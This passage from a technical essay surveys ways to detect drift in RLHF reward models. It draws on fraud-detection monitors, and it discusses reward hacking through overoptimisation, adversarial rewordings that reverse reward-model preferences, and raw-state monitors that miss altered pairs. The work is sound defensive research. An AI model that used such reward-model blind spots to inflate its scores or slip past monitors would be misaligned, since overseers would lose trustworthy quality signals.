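so that cases of a kind that people rarely check count for more. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the investigators' labels, and the alerts became less precise. The payments most likely to be checked were also the ones most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave the least weight to the most useful examples. It did help in a control experiment in which they drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

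The correction works well for measuring an error rate if the operator sets the chances of selection in advance. In the example, reviewers could check 80 random close pairs and 20 random pairs from the rest each day. After five days, they would have labelled 100 pairs from the rest and found about 20 disagreements instead of the previous 10, a rise of more than three standard deviations. The estimate for the whole stream would be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%, which is correct. The plain average of all the reviews would rise only from 34% to 36%, which is easy to overlook.

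Fraud companies find it hard to set aside checks in this way. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect that investigators would ignore requests to look at payments that are probably genuine. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a compromise in which a few of the 100 daily checks go to exploration and the rest to the riskiest cases. It also cites earlier work which found that selective labelling can miss drift far from the cases it selects, and that random sampling is better at finding such drift. A reward-model operator has less reason to limit exploration, because paid raters can judge an ordinary pair as easily as a suspicious one, and the time they spend on it doesn't leave a stolen card active.

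Another of Carcillo and colleagues' methods does not carry over to reward models. Only about 0.2% of their payments were fraudulent, so they could take unchecked payments at random, label them all genuine and mislabel about one in 500. Preference pairs have no default label that is so likely to be correct.

The share of checked cards that prove fraudulent is also a poor measure of whether the model has changed. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, that share peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. Similarly, if reviewers of a chatbot find fewer bad answers among the flagged ones, the chatbot may have improved, or the flagging may have got worse. Reviewers need the late labels or a random sample to tell which.

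### Comparing windows of scores

While an operator waits for labels, the scores themselves are available. The simplest check compares their distribution in a current window with that in a reference window. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). The operator divides the range of scores into bins, often so that each holds a tenth of the reference scores, and calculates

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

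where pᵢ is the share of reference scores in bin i and qᵢ is the share of current scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. It uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. With n scores in one window and m in the other, D exceeds about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m) only 5% of the time if nothing has changed.

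Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed and their average rises by 0.4 standard deviations. The lowest of the ten reference bins now holds 4.6% of the scores instead of 10%, which adds 0.041 to the PSI. The highest bin holds 18.9% and adds 0.057. The PSI across all ten bins is 0.15, and it approaches 0.4² = 0.16 with finer bins. D is also about 0.16, because 58% of the old scores and 42% of the new ones lie below the midpoint between the two averages.

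With 5,000 scores per window, the 5% limit for D is 0.027. If the scores are independent, a gap of 0.16 or more would occur by chance with a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁴. Yet the PSI is below 0.2, which Solozobov gives as the common industry threshold for drift, so many dashboards would show no alarm. The threshold also doesn't adjust for window size. When nothing has changed, a ten-bin PSI averages roughly 9 · (1/n + 1/m) for windows of n and m scores. That is 0.004 for windows of 5,000 scores but 0.18 for windows of 100, so a team with small windows would often get false alarms.

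Neither number shows whether the scores have become wrong. The same PSI and D could result if the policy improved and its answers deserve the higher scores, if users switched to easier questions, or if the policy picked up a phrase that the reward model overrates. Solozobov cites a supply-chain forecasting case in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the deployed models was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

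The opposite failure, in which label-free measures miss a real change, is just as important. Solozobov altered the records of 1.37 million loans, in some trials changing the borrowers' data and in others only the outcomes. Changing the borrowers' data raised the PSI of the credit scores by up to 0.92, but changing only the outcomes had no effect on any of the four label-free measures, because none of them used the outcomes.

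### Comparing windows of text

A single score discards most of the information in a prompt and an answer, so two very different sets of answers can have the same distribution of scores. Embeddings keep much more of that information, but each has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and checking them one at a time would miss changes in how they relate to each other.

A classifier can test all of them together. The operator labels each item by the window it came from, trains a classifier to predict that label and tests it on held-out items. If the windows are alike, its accuracy will be close to 50%. With 10,000 test items, half from each window, the standard error is half a percentage point, so 52% would be strong evidence of a change. In the example of the shifted scores, the best possible classifier would be 58% accurate.

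Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, applied this method to Belgian card payments from 92 days in spring 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a classifier to tell the two days apart, using 20,000 payments from each, and tested it on another 5,000 from each. The better it did, the more the days differed. They then grouped similar days and got four clusters that almost matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays.

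The changes the method had found were real, but they recur and do little harm. Adding an input for which of the four groups a day belonged to raised a fraud classifier's average precision-recall score only from 0.199 to 0.204, and lowered the score in two of the five test weeks. Use of a chatbot for schoolwork and office tasks probably follows a similar calendar, so its operator would do better to compare a Sunday with earlier Sundays than with the Friday before.

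Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is an alternative that requires no classifier. It needs a function k that measures how similar two embeddings are, and compares similarity within the windows with similarity between them:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y),

where x and x′ come from the reference window and y and y′ from the current one. The result is near zero when the windows have the same distribution. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the operator can shuffle the items between the windows many times and recalculate it. The classifier has the advantage that the operator can inspect which items it finds easiest to assign to the current window.

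### Feedzai's monitor and its alarm reports

*Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes SAMM, a system that combines a comparison of scores with a classifier of this kind. It was built at the fraud-detection company Feedzai to detect sudden changes, over hours or days, before any labels arrive.

They give two examples to show why an explanation is needed. When a shop puts a popular item on sale, a rush of genuine orders can resemble fraud, so the model raises more false alarms and the company should make it less strict. When fraudsters use a new kind of attack, the model misses more fraud and the company should make it stricter. Both events change the distribution of scores but require opposite responses. The company can't choose the response from the direction of the change alone, because an attack that the model recognises also produces high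 scores. The distribution can also change because a data feed is broken, which requires a software repair.

**The signal.** SAMM compares the latest half-day's worth of payments with the three days' worth immediately before them. It makes a histogram of the scores in each window, P and Q, and calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2,

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With entropy in bits, the result runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms that do not overlap. The shift of 0.4 standard deviations would give about 0.03. Pinto and colleagues also tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and two similar measures, and found little difference apart from more noise in some of them. They fixed the number of payments in each window, not its duration, so that the amount of random variation stays constant.

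SAMM raises an alarm when the signal exceeds a threshold, the 95th percentile of its own past values. To avoid storing all of those values, SAMM keeps a fixed number of bins that should each contain an equal share of them. Each new value makes one bin too full, so the algorithm moves the boundaries between bins until the shares are equal again, and it uses the boundary at the 95th percentile as the threshold.

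A threshold set at the signal's 95th percentile adapts to each stream without tuning, but it raises an alarm whenever the signal is unusually high, whether or not the change does any harm. Even if the stream is stable, the signal will be above the threshold 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year in total.

After an alarm, SAMM trains a set of decision trees to separate the payments in the current window from those in the reference window, using the fraud score and all the other data on each payment. Its report shows the 100 payments that the trees score as most likely to come from the current window, in ranked order, and the ten or so features that were most useful for separating the windows. Ideally, the report for an alarm caused by a sale would show the same product in many rows, bought by customers with long histories.

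The trees could separate the two windows using a feature that merely increases with time, such as a running order number, so SAMM removes features that correlate with time before training the trees. Text would need the same precaution, since a mention of last week's news separates two windows of chatbot conversations without revealing anything useful.

Each report also includes a check on its ranking. SAMM removes the top-ranked payments from the current window, recalculates the signal, and compares the result with that of removing payments at random. If the top-ranked payments caused the alarm, removing them should lower the signal much faster.

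### What Feedzai's experts made of the reports

Pinto and colleagues tested SAMM on five data sets with 22.3 million payments in total. Three came from different regions of a transport company and two from an online retailer, and each covered about seven months. Records of past anomalies are hard to collect systematically, so the researchers asked data scientists who worked with the data every day to judge 100 reports. Of these, 52 were on alarms and 48 were on quiet periods, when the signal was close to zero. The data scientists weren't told which were which.

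The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how sure they were that the alarm was real and how clearly they could see a pattern in the payments. They rated the alarm again after seeing the plot of the removal check. The table gives the p-values for the difference between real alarms and quiet periods, where values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Question | All data | Transport company | Online retailer |
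|---|---|---|---|
| Is the alarm real? | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.370 |
| Is there a clear pattern? | 0.220 | 0.037 | 0.822 |
| Is it real, given the plot? | 0.00006 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The result in the last row is weak evidence, because the plot is derived from the same signal that selected the alarms. In a quiet period that signal is already near zero and cannot fall much. The experts may just have learned to read the plot. The middle row matters more for telling a sale from an attack, and in that row the reports helped for only one of the two companies. Some experts said afterwards that they did not have time to study the reports. The experiment did not measure whether SAMM led anyone to the right response, or how much sooner they reached it.

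The retailer's poor results may be due to its threshold, which the researchers had lowered to the 85th percentile because they expected more unusual events. In one of the retailer's two regions, a new fraud model went live during the period, which sent the signal above 0.01 and left it at a different level afterwards. The lower threshold suited the period after the deployment but probably caused many false alarms before it. Operators of reward models should therefore start a new reference window after every deployment.

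SAMM's moving reference window also makes it miss slow change. If reward scores rose by 0.4 standard deviations over 100 days, the centres of SAMM's two windows would be less than two days apart, so the windows' average scores would differ by only about 0.007 standard deviations. A fixed reference window would catch the rise, but it would also detect harmless changes as they accumulate. In Solozobov's 11 years of loan data, ordinary changes eventually pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum without any tampering. Using both kinds of window seems sensible, with the fixed one renewed whenever fresh labels confirm that the reward model is still accurate.

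The alarm report may be the most useful part of SAMM for reward models, although no one appears to have tested it there. The trees could use the topic, language and length of each conversation, the policy version and the reward score. Embeddings would be less suitable because a reader can't interpret the importance of a single embedding dimension. A reviewer could then read the top 100 answers and send them for rating, which would provide labels where the change occurred.

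### Errors that move from one group to another

Comparisons of whole windows can also miss a change that cancels out in the total. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) simulated such a case in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, using 500 batches of 1,000 payments, about 4% of them fraudulent. Thirty percent of the payments came from a group of customers who were no more likely than others to commit fraud. From batch 300 on, a retrained model wrongly treated membership of this group as a sign of fraud.

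The model's cut-off was adjusted to keep the total share of declined payments at 12.5%, as operators often do after retraining. Losses from missed fraud barely changed, from 0.023 to 0.024 per payment. Neither the total share of declined payments nor the losses triggered an alarm in the next 200 batches. Meanwhile, the share of legitimate payments that the model declined rose from 11% to 25% in the affected group and fell from 11% to 5% among everyone else.

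Aldridge and Krawciw detected the change by measuring how far the model's wrong decisions were from its cut-off. In their set-up, declining a genuine payment costs 0.1 and missing a fraud costs 1, so the model declines a payment when its estimated probability of fraud exceeds 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. For each wrong decision, they divided the cost of the mistake by the gap between the cost the model had predicted and the actual cost. This ratio is 0.91 for a genuine payment declined at an estimated 10% and 0.45 for one declined at 20%, so the pooled ratio falls when wrong decisions move further from the cut-off. It fell from 0.769 to 0.745 and triggered an alarm 13 batches after the change.

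This measure needs no list of groups to watch, but it needs true labels, so at a real company its results would arrive weeks late. If the operator had already known which group to watch, tracking the share of that group's payments that the model declined would have been much simpler and faster. That share would have roughly doubled in the first batch, and calculating it takes no labels. The simulation is entirely synthetic and was designed to keep the decline rate steady, so it shows that totals can hide such a change, but not how often they do.

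Retraining a reward model could cause the same kind of shift. Suppose its agreement with raters is 75% in every language. After an update, it falls to 60% in Spanish, which accounts for a fifth of the pairs, and rises to 78.75% in the others. Overall agreement is still 75%. To see the change, the operator would have to track agreement by language, and probably by topic, answer length and group of raters too. But each additional group brings more false alarms. With 50 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate, two or three would look abnormal at every check. A threshold of 0.1% per group would keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but the operator would then need many more labels from the smaller groups to distinguish a real decline from chance.

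## Reward models given unfamiliar prompts and answers

Payment data can only suggest how a reward model behaves when its inputs change. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one directly in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. The model came from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and its training data included English texts, each with two summaries and a label for the one people preferred. It chose the preferred summary in 72.3% of such pairs.

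### Translated and scrambled summaries

The researchers machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original labels. The table gives averages over the three languages.

| Texts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
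| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, while translating only the source texts lowered it by 2.0. (Liu and colleagues attribute the 65.7% figure to random word changes, but it comes from translation.) The translation software may have caused some of this loss. If it garbled a good summary, people might no longer prefer that summary, and the reward model's lower score for it would be correct despite the old label.

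Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. Confidence here is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the higher-scoring answer. LeVine and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the differences, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

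The researchers also scrambled the English text to vary how unfamiliar it was, inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. At a rate of 25%, a question about whether a relationship could be fixed became "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". When they scrambled the summaries slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on ordinary English. The model was therefore most overconfident on mildly unfamiliar answers, the kind a deployed chatbot is most likely to produce. Translation had about the same effect as scrambling 15% of the words.

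To detect unfamiliar pairs, the researchers adapted a measure from ordinary classifiers, the energy score:

S = −log(e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

The energy score, S, is high when the reward model gives both answers low scores. For answers scoring 2.0 and 0.8, S is −2.26. If both scores drop by 3, S rises to 0.74, even though the gap between them is unchanged. The AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar pair has a higher S than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. For translated summaries, the AUROC was 0.73. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, S misclassified 71% of the other.

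An AUROC of 0.73 is too weak for judging single pairs but could be enough for comparing windows. If S is normally distributed, it corresponds to a shift of about 0.86 standard deviations. Two windows of 100 pairs would easily reveal that shift if every summary had changed language. If only 5% had changed, the average of S would move by 0.043 standard deviations, and each window would need about 10,000 pairs for a difference of three standard errors. This is feasible because scoring a pair takes little compute.

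A bigger problem is that S depends on the absolute level of the scores, which training on preference pairs does not determine. S would also rise if the policy started writing two bad answers to every prompt, even in a style common in the reward model's training data.

### Newer reward models lose accuracy too

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from six newer language models with one to eight billion parameters. Those trained on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, were right on 75.2% of held-out pairs. Their accuracy fell to 66.5% when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, and to 62.1% on maths and code. A second group, trained on maths, scored 97.1% on held-out maths but 50.5% on code and general chat, no better than guessing.

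A high benchmark rank does not guarantee stability either. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models under ten kinds of perturbation. On chat data, all ten had a highly significant effect on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model with top results on RewardBench. Only six had a significant effect on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which is older but larger.

Reward models also score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2*, which uses new human prompts, than on the original RewardBench. That drop overstates the effect of unfamiliar prompts, because the new benchmark is also harder by design.

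### Rewordings that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for the cause of such failures. These convert a model's internal state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each nonzero number tends to correspond to one recognisable feature of the text.

The researchers found the words that most affected a reward model's scores, had GPT-4o reword the answers at those points, and repeated this until the other answer scored higher. In a second set of trials, they added a warning to the better answer and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe. They then trained a small classifier to tell the altered pairs from the originals.

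For the same Skywork V2 model on safety data, a classifier that used the raw internal state identified reworded pairs with 50.9% accuracy, almost exactly chance. With the sparse features, it reached 94.6%. For pairs with added sentences, accuracy was 68.9% with the raw state and 93.9% with the sparse features. A classifier that uses raw internal states can therefore perform near chance at detecting altered pairs even when the reward model gets every one of them wrong.

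The classifier used only the difference between the two answers' internal states, so anything that the rewording added equally to both cancelled out. A monitor that examined each answer separately might do better. The sparse-feature classifier also learned from labelled examples of the same kind of alteration, which an operator would not have. Because the originals were not reworded, the result doesn't show whether this classifier would ignore harmless rewording.

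The researchers also used the sparse features to correct the scores. This restored the right preference for 81.3% of the pairs with added sentences but only 20.5% of the reworded pairs. It also reversed 4–6% of the preferences that were already right.

### How training the policy changes the inputs

Training a chatbot's policy on reward model scores can have an effect similar to deliberately rewording its answers to fool the reward model. Developers typically collect preference pairs from an early version of the policy. Training then moves the policy toward answers that were not in the reward model's training data, even if users keep asking the same questions.

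Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more data from the early policy would not generally solve this. No reward model can represent human judgement exactly, so training finds the closest fit on the early policy's answers. Let θ₁ be the parameters of that fit and θₜ the best parameters for the answers of a later policy. Then

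loss of θ₁ on the later answers ≥ loss of θₜ on the later answers,

and the two are usually equal only before the policy has changed.

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but a crude reward model can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. If all its training answers have between 50 and 200 words, it will learn that longer is better, and training on more answers of those lengths won't change that. A policy trained on its scores might then write 600-word answers.

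Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model at intervals on the same old pairs, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write:

w = [πₜ(a) · πₜ(b)] / [π₁(a) · π₁(b)],

where π₁ and πₜ are the probabilities that the early and current policies give to each answer. This needs no new labels, and it produced better policies than standard training on a summarization task and a chatbot task. The weights can become extreme, however. If each of an answer's 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely. Raising the weights to a power below 1 moderates them but makes the correction incomplete. And if the old pairs contain no 600-word answers, no weighting can show that people dislike them.

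### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model may make more mistakes when users bring new topics, but nothing favours scores that are too high over scores that are too low. Training a policy on the scores does favour answers that score too high, because it reinforces them along with answers whose high scores are accurate. Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the score while true quality falls.

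Choosing the highest-scoring answer inflates the score even while quality is improving. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of about 3.5, half of which is error. The other half is a gain in quality of about 1.8, so picking this answer is still worthwhile. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the policy moves away from the training data, as in the 600-word example.

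*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton produced such a decline in an experiment that used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same kind of decline on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. Four language models judged each solution, and the policy's reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". The policy's accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, so a dashboard of average scores would have shown improvement throughout.

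The energy score would be misleading here because it classes prompt-answer pairs with high rewards as familiar. Overoptimised answers would therefore appear more familiar than the reward model's own training data.

### DIAL adapts the reward model to new answers

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a way to keep a reward model accurate on new answers without labelling them. The method, DIAL, trains on old labelled pairs and new unlabelled answers together. An extra output, the critic, learns to estimate how far apart the embeddings of the old and new text are. Training adjusts the underlying language model to reduce this distance while still fitting the old preferences. If this works, good new answers have embeddings close to those of good old ones and get similar scores.

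In one experiment, Wu and Choudhury sampled answers from the policy after each round of training and adapted the reward model to them. The prompts were potentially harmful questions, and they measured true quality as the rate at which the policy correctly complied or refused. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This is encouraging, but the task has only two outcomes, and open-ended questions give a policy more ways to earn undeserved scores.

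DIAL was less effective when the new data differed more. When the data changed from short arguments to full essays, DIAL raised the correlation with human grades from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 from training on labelled essays.

Wu and Choudhury also prove a limit on the reward model's error:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ · K · W.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old data must move to match the new data. K is the most the reward can change per unit of distance. If K is 1, W is 0.2 and the old error is 25%, the new error is at most 35%, but it could also fall to 20%. A small W therefore limits how much the error can rise, but a large W does not show that it has risen. The proof assumes that people's preferences are the same in both datasets, so it does not cover concept drift.

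DIAL trains the reward model to give old and new answers similar embeddings, so a drift detector that uses those embeddings would gradually lose its signal. A detector that uses the policy's embeddings could instead raise an alarm over identical text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that the same prompt and answer produced very different internal states at different stages of the policy's training. An operator should therefore compute embeddings with a separate model that never changes.

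### Fair-RLHF's drift detector

Mathew and Harshit (2025), in *Counterfactual Reward Model Training for Bias Mitigation in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, put a drift detector into a feedback pipeline called Fair-RLHF. It trains an autoencoder on early data and, like ABCD, treats a rise in reconstruction error as a sign of drift. It then combines this error with the PSI and the Jensen-Shannon divergence into a drift term, which enters a trust score for each batch:

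trust = 1 − (α · drift + β · uncertainty + γ · rule violations + δ · classification error + ζ · counterfactual change).

The last term is the average change in the model's output when someone alters a protected attribute in the input.

The evaluation does not support the design. The "reward model" is a classifier that labels news articles as fake or true, and no policy learns from it. Mathew and Harshit divided the articles into ten batches by date and altered the topics, sources and wording in the last five. They report 89.12% accuracy at spotting fake news, but they do not report the detection delay or the false alarm rate. Their comparison with simpler monitors consists of ratings such as "Low" and "Very High".

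The trust score includes the classification error, so it tends to fall when accuracy falls, and calculating it requires labels. The paper also defines uncertainty in two contradictory ways, and under one of them a more confident classifier gets a lower trust score. In the benchmark, ABCD(X) detected permuted features almost perfectly but missed filtered ones, and those results are a better guide to what an autoencoder can do.

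### DriftGuard tests signals specific to harm

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitored a classifier that flags toxic comments, and gave each signal its own alarm threshold. One test compared earlier comments from the Civil Comments data set with comments from 2017. In the other, the classifier was trained on comments from one data set and applied to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers. The table shows five of the seven signals, with alarms in bold.

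| Signal | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts overall | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of identity-based attacks | 0.005 | **+0.033** | not available |
| Average uncertainty (entropy) | 0.03 | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Average predicted toxicity | 0.03 | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | 0.005 | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

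The rise in identity-based attacks is the best evidence that a harm-specific signal can reveal changes that overall statistics miss. The rate of these attacks rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the overall distance stayed far below its threshold. But this signal relied on human annotations, so a live system would get it late.

The share of all comments that are toxic but missed is harder to interpret, because it rises if the classifier gets worse and also if toxic comments become more common. In the 2017 data, about half the comments were toxic and the classifier caught 84.5% of them. Xin and colleagues had set its cut-off to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the earlier data. The figures would fit either of two explanations: the classifier's catch rate fell from 87% to 84.5% while toxic comments stayed equally common, or toxic comments rose from 43% to 50% of the total while the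 classifier hardly changed.

On DynaHate the classifier clearly got worse, catching only 71% of toxic comments. The overall distance came close to raising an alarm and would have raised one at a threshold of 0.25, so this test does not rule out detecting the change with an overall statistic. Entropy, which requires no labels, rose sharply here but barely moved on Civil Comments, where the classifier had lost little if any accuracy. Xin and colleagues ran no test on unchanged data, so the false alarm rates of these signals are unknown.

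A reward-model operator could use the same idea by separately tracking pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and measuring the share in which the unsafe answer scores higher. Using a share rather than a count prevents an alarm when such pairs merely become more common.

### Which signals follow accuracy

The score margin, the gap between the scores of two answers, is the easiest signal to collect. Razin and colleagues measured both margin and accuracy, dividing each model's margins by the standard deviation of its scores on the same data. They tested ordinary reward models and implicit ones, which score an answer by how much the language model's training has raised its probability. The table shows how margin and accuracy differed from their values on familiar data.

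| Training data and model type | New data | Accuracy (points) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, ordinary | Reworded or translated | −8.7 | −4% |
| Chat, ordinary | Maths and code | −13.1 | −20% |
| Chat, implicit | Reworded or translated | −4.4 | −6% |
| Chat, implicit | Maths and code | +7.4 | −11% |
| Maths, ordinary | Other maths | +1.7 | +4% |
| Maths, ordinary | Chat and code | −46.6 | −53% |
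| Maths, implicit | Other maths | −45.7 | −25% |
| Maths, implicit | Chat and code | −45.5 | −56% |

Margin and accuracy moved in the same direction in seven of the eight cases, but the size of the change in one was a poor guide to the size of the change in the other. The ordinary chat models lost almost nine points of accuracy on reworded and translated answers, though their margin hardly changed. The implicit models gained accuracy on maths and code while their margin shrank.

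LeVine and colleagues' figures suggest the same weakness. If their model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equaled its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, confidence fell from 87% to 81% when they translated the source texts, which did little harm, but only to 86% when they translated the summaries, which did much more. So a collapse in the margin is a good reason to collect labels, but a steady margin doesn't show that the model is still working well.

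Disagreement among several reward models has a firmer link to accuracy. If two models choose different answers from a pair with one right choice, exactly one of them is wrong. Therefore

average error = ½ · (share of pairs on which they disagree) + (share on which both are wrong).

If two models disagree on 40% of pairs, their average error is at least 20%, whatever the correct labels are. That proves accuracy has declined only if the average error used to be below 20%. Still, no other label-free signal considered here sets a minimum on the error.

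*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models that perform alike on their training data can give sharply different scores once the policy has moved. But some disagreement is normal. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten scoring layers trained on top of one language model with the same preference data produced scores that varied substantially. The operator should therefore measure disagreement in a reference window first, then look for an increase.

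Low disagreement among reward models is weak evidence of accuracy, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had learned to favour answers containing apologies. If every model in a group had learned this, a policy could fill its answers with apologies and all the models would give them high scores. A policy trained on the group's average score would tend to find such shared mistakes through overoptimisation.

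Some reward models estimate their own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes one that gives each answer a range of scores, built so that a chosen share of the true ratings, say 90%, fall inside. This guarantee assumes that old and new data are interchangeable, which drift violates, so checking the ranges against new ratings can reveal drift. If only 80% of 200 new ratings fell inside their ranges, the shortfall from the expected 90% would be almost five standard errors.

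Embedding distance mainly measures how unfamiliar a text is, which can differ from how poorly the reward model judges it. Almost any two-sample test could separate French source texts from English ones, yet switching to French lowered the accuracy of LeVine and colleagues' model by only two points. Conversely, the rewordings that reversed the Skywork model's preferences produced raw internal states nearly indistinguishable from those for the original texts. Embedding distance is more useful for choosing which answers to send to raters, along with a random sample in case the harmful change is in text that looks familiar.

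## A monitor that tolerates changed inputs and alarms on changed labels

An operator who gets new labels every day will want to test for drift every day, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily tests of a stream that never changes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Rerunning the test on all the data so far after each new observation raises this chance more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. For a running average of normally distributed observations, the chance is about 19% after ten tests and 37% after a hundred, but it keeps rising toward 100% as testing continues.

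### Thirty days without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms from five drift detectors on about 30,000 census records with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, a batch of records was drawn at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The detectors were the PSI, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, MMD, a classifier trained to tell the day's batch from the reference data, and LSDD, which directly estimates the difference between two distributions. The table gives the number of days with a false alarm, averaged over five runs.

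| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The PSI is expected to fail on small batches, because with 50 records chance alone brings its average close to the alarm threshold of 0.2. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov result is more puzzling. One test a day at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and testing each feature separately should give about 15, yet the average never exceeded 0.4. Singh may have required several features to differ before counting an alarm, in which case other set-ups would do worse.

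Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms. The detailed counts don't support this, because they are identical with and without the correction at every batch size.

A detector with a low false alarm rate is of little use if it also misses real changes. When Singh gradually increased the ages in the data by 20 years, MMD never raised an alarm, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised one on 90% of the days with drift.

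Another approach is to set the threshold by simulation. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran 50 unchanged streams through a Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector, recorded the highest value in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. This accounts for repeated testing, but only over streams of the simulated length with similar traffic. On more varied traffic, the false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high.

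### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Test martingales let an operator look at the results as often as they like. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the data have changed. The bets are fair, so if nothing has changed, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. A test martingale is the gambler's running wealth, M. Before each observation X arrives, the gambler chooses a rule b that turns it into a multiplier:

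Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · bₜ(Xₜ), where bₜ(Xₜ) averages 1 if nothing has changed.

Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich:

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. On an unchanged stream, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the stream runs. The bets on such a stream are fair, so a gambler's average wealth cannot exceed the initial 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were 6%, a gambler who stopped there would have at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 on average, which fair bets do not allow.

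For example, suppose a reward model has disagreed with raters on 30% of pairs and the gambler suspects the rate is now 40%. Each disagreement multiplies the gambler's wealth by 40/30 = 1.333, and each agreement multiplies it by 60/70 = 0.857. If the rate is still 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.333 + 0.7 × 0.857 = 1, so the bet is fair.

| Label | Rater and reward model | Multiplier | Wealth |
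|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disagree | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 2 | agree | 0.857 | 1.143 |
| 3 | disagree | 1.333 | 1.524 |
| 4 | disagree | 1.333 | 2.032 |
| 5 | agree | 0.857 | 1.741 |

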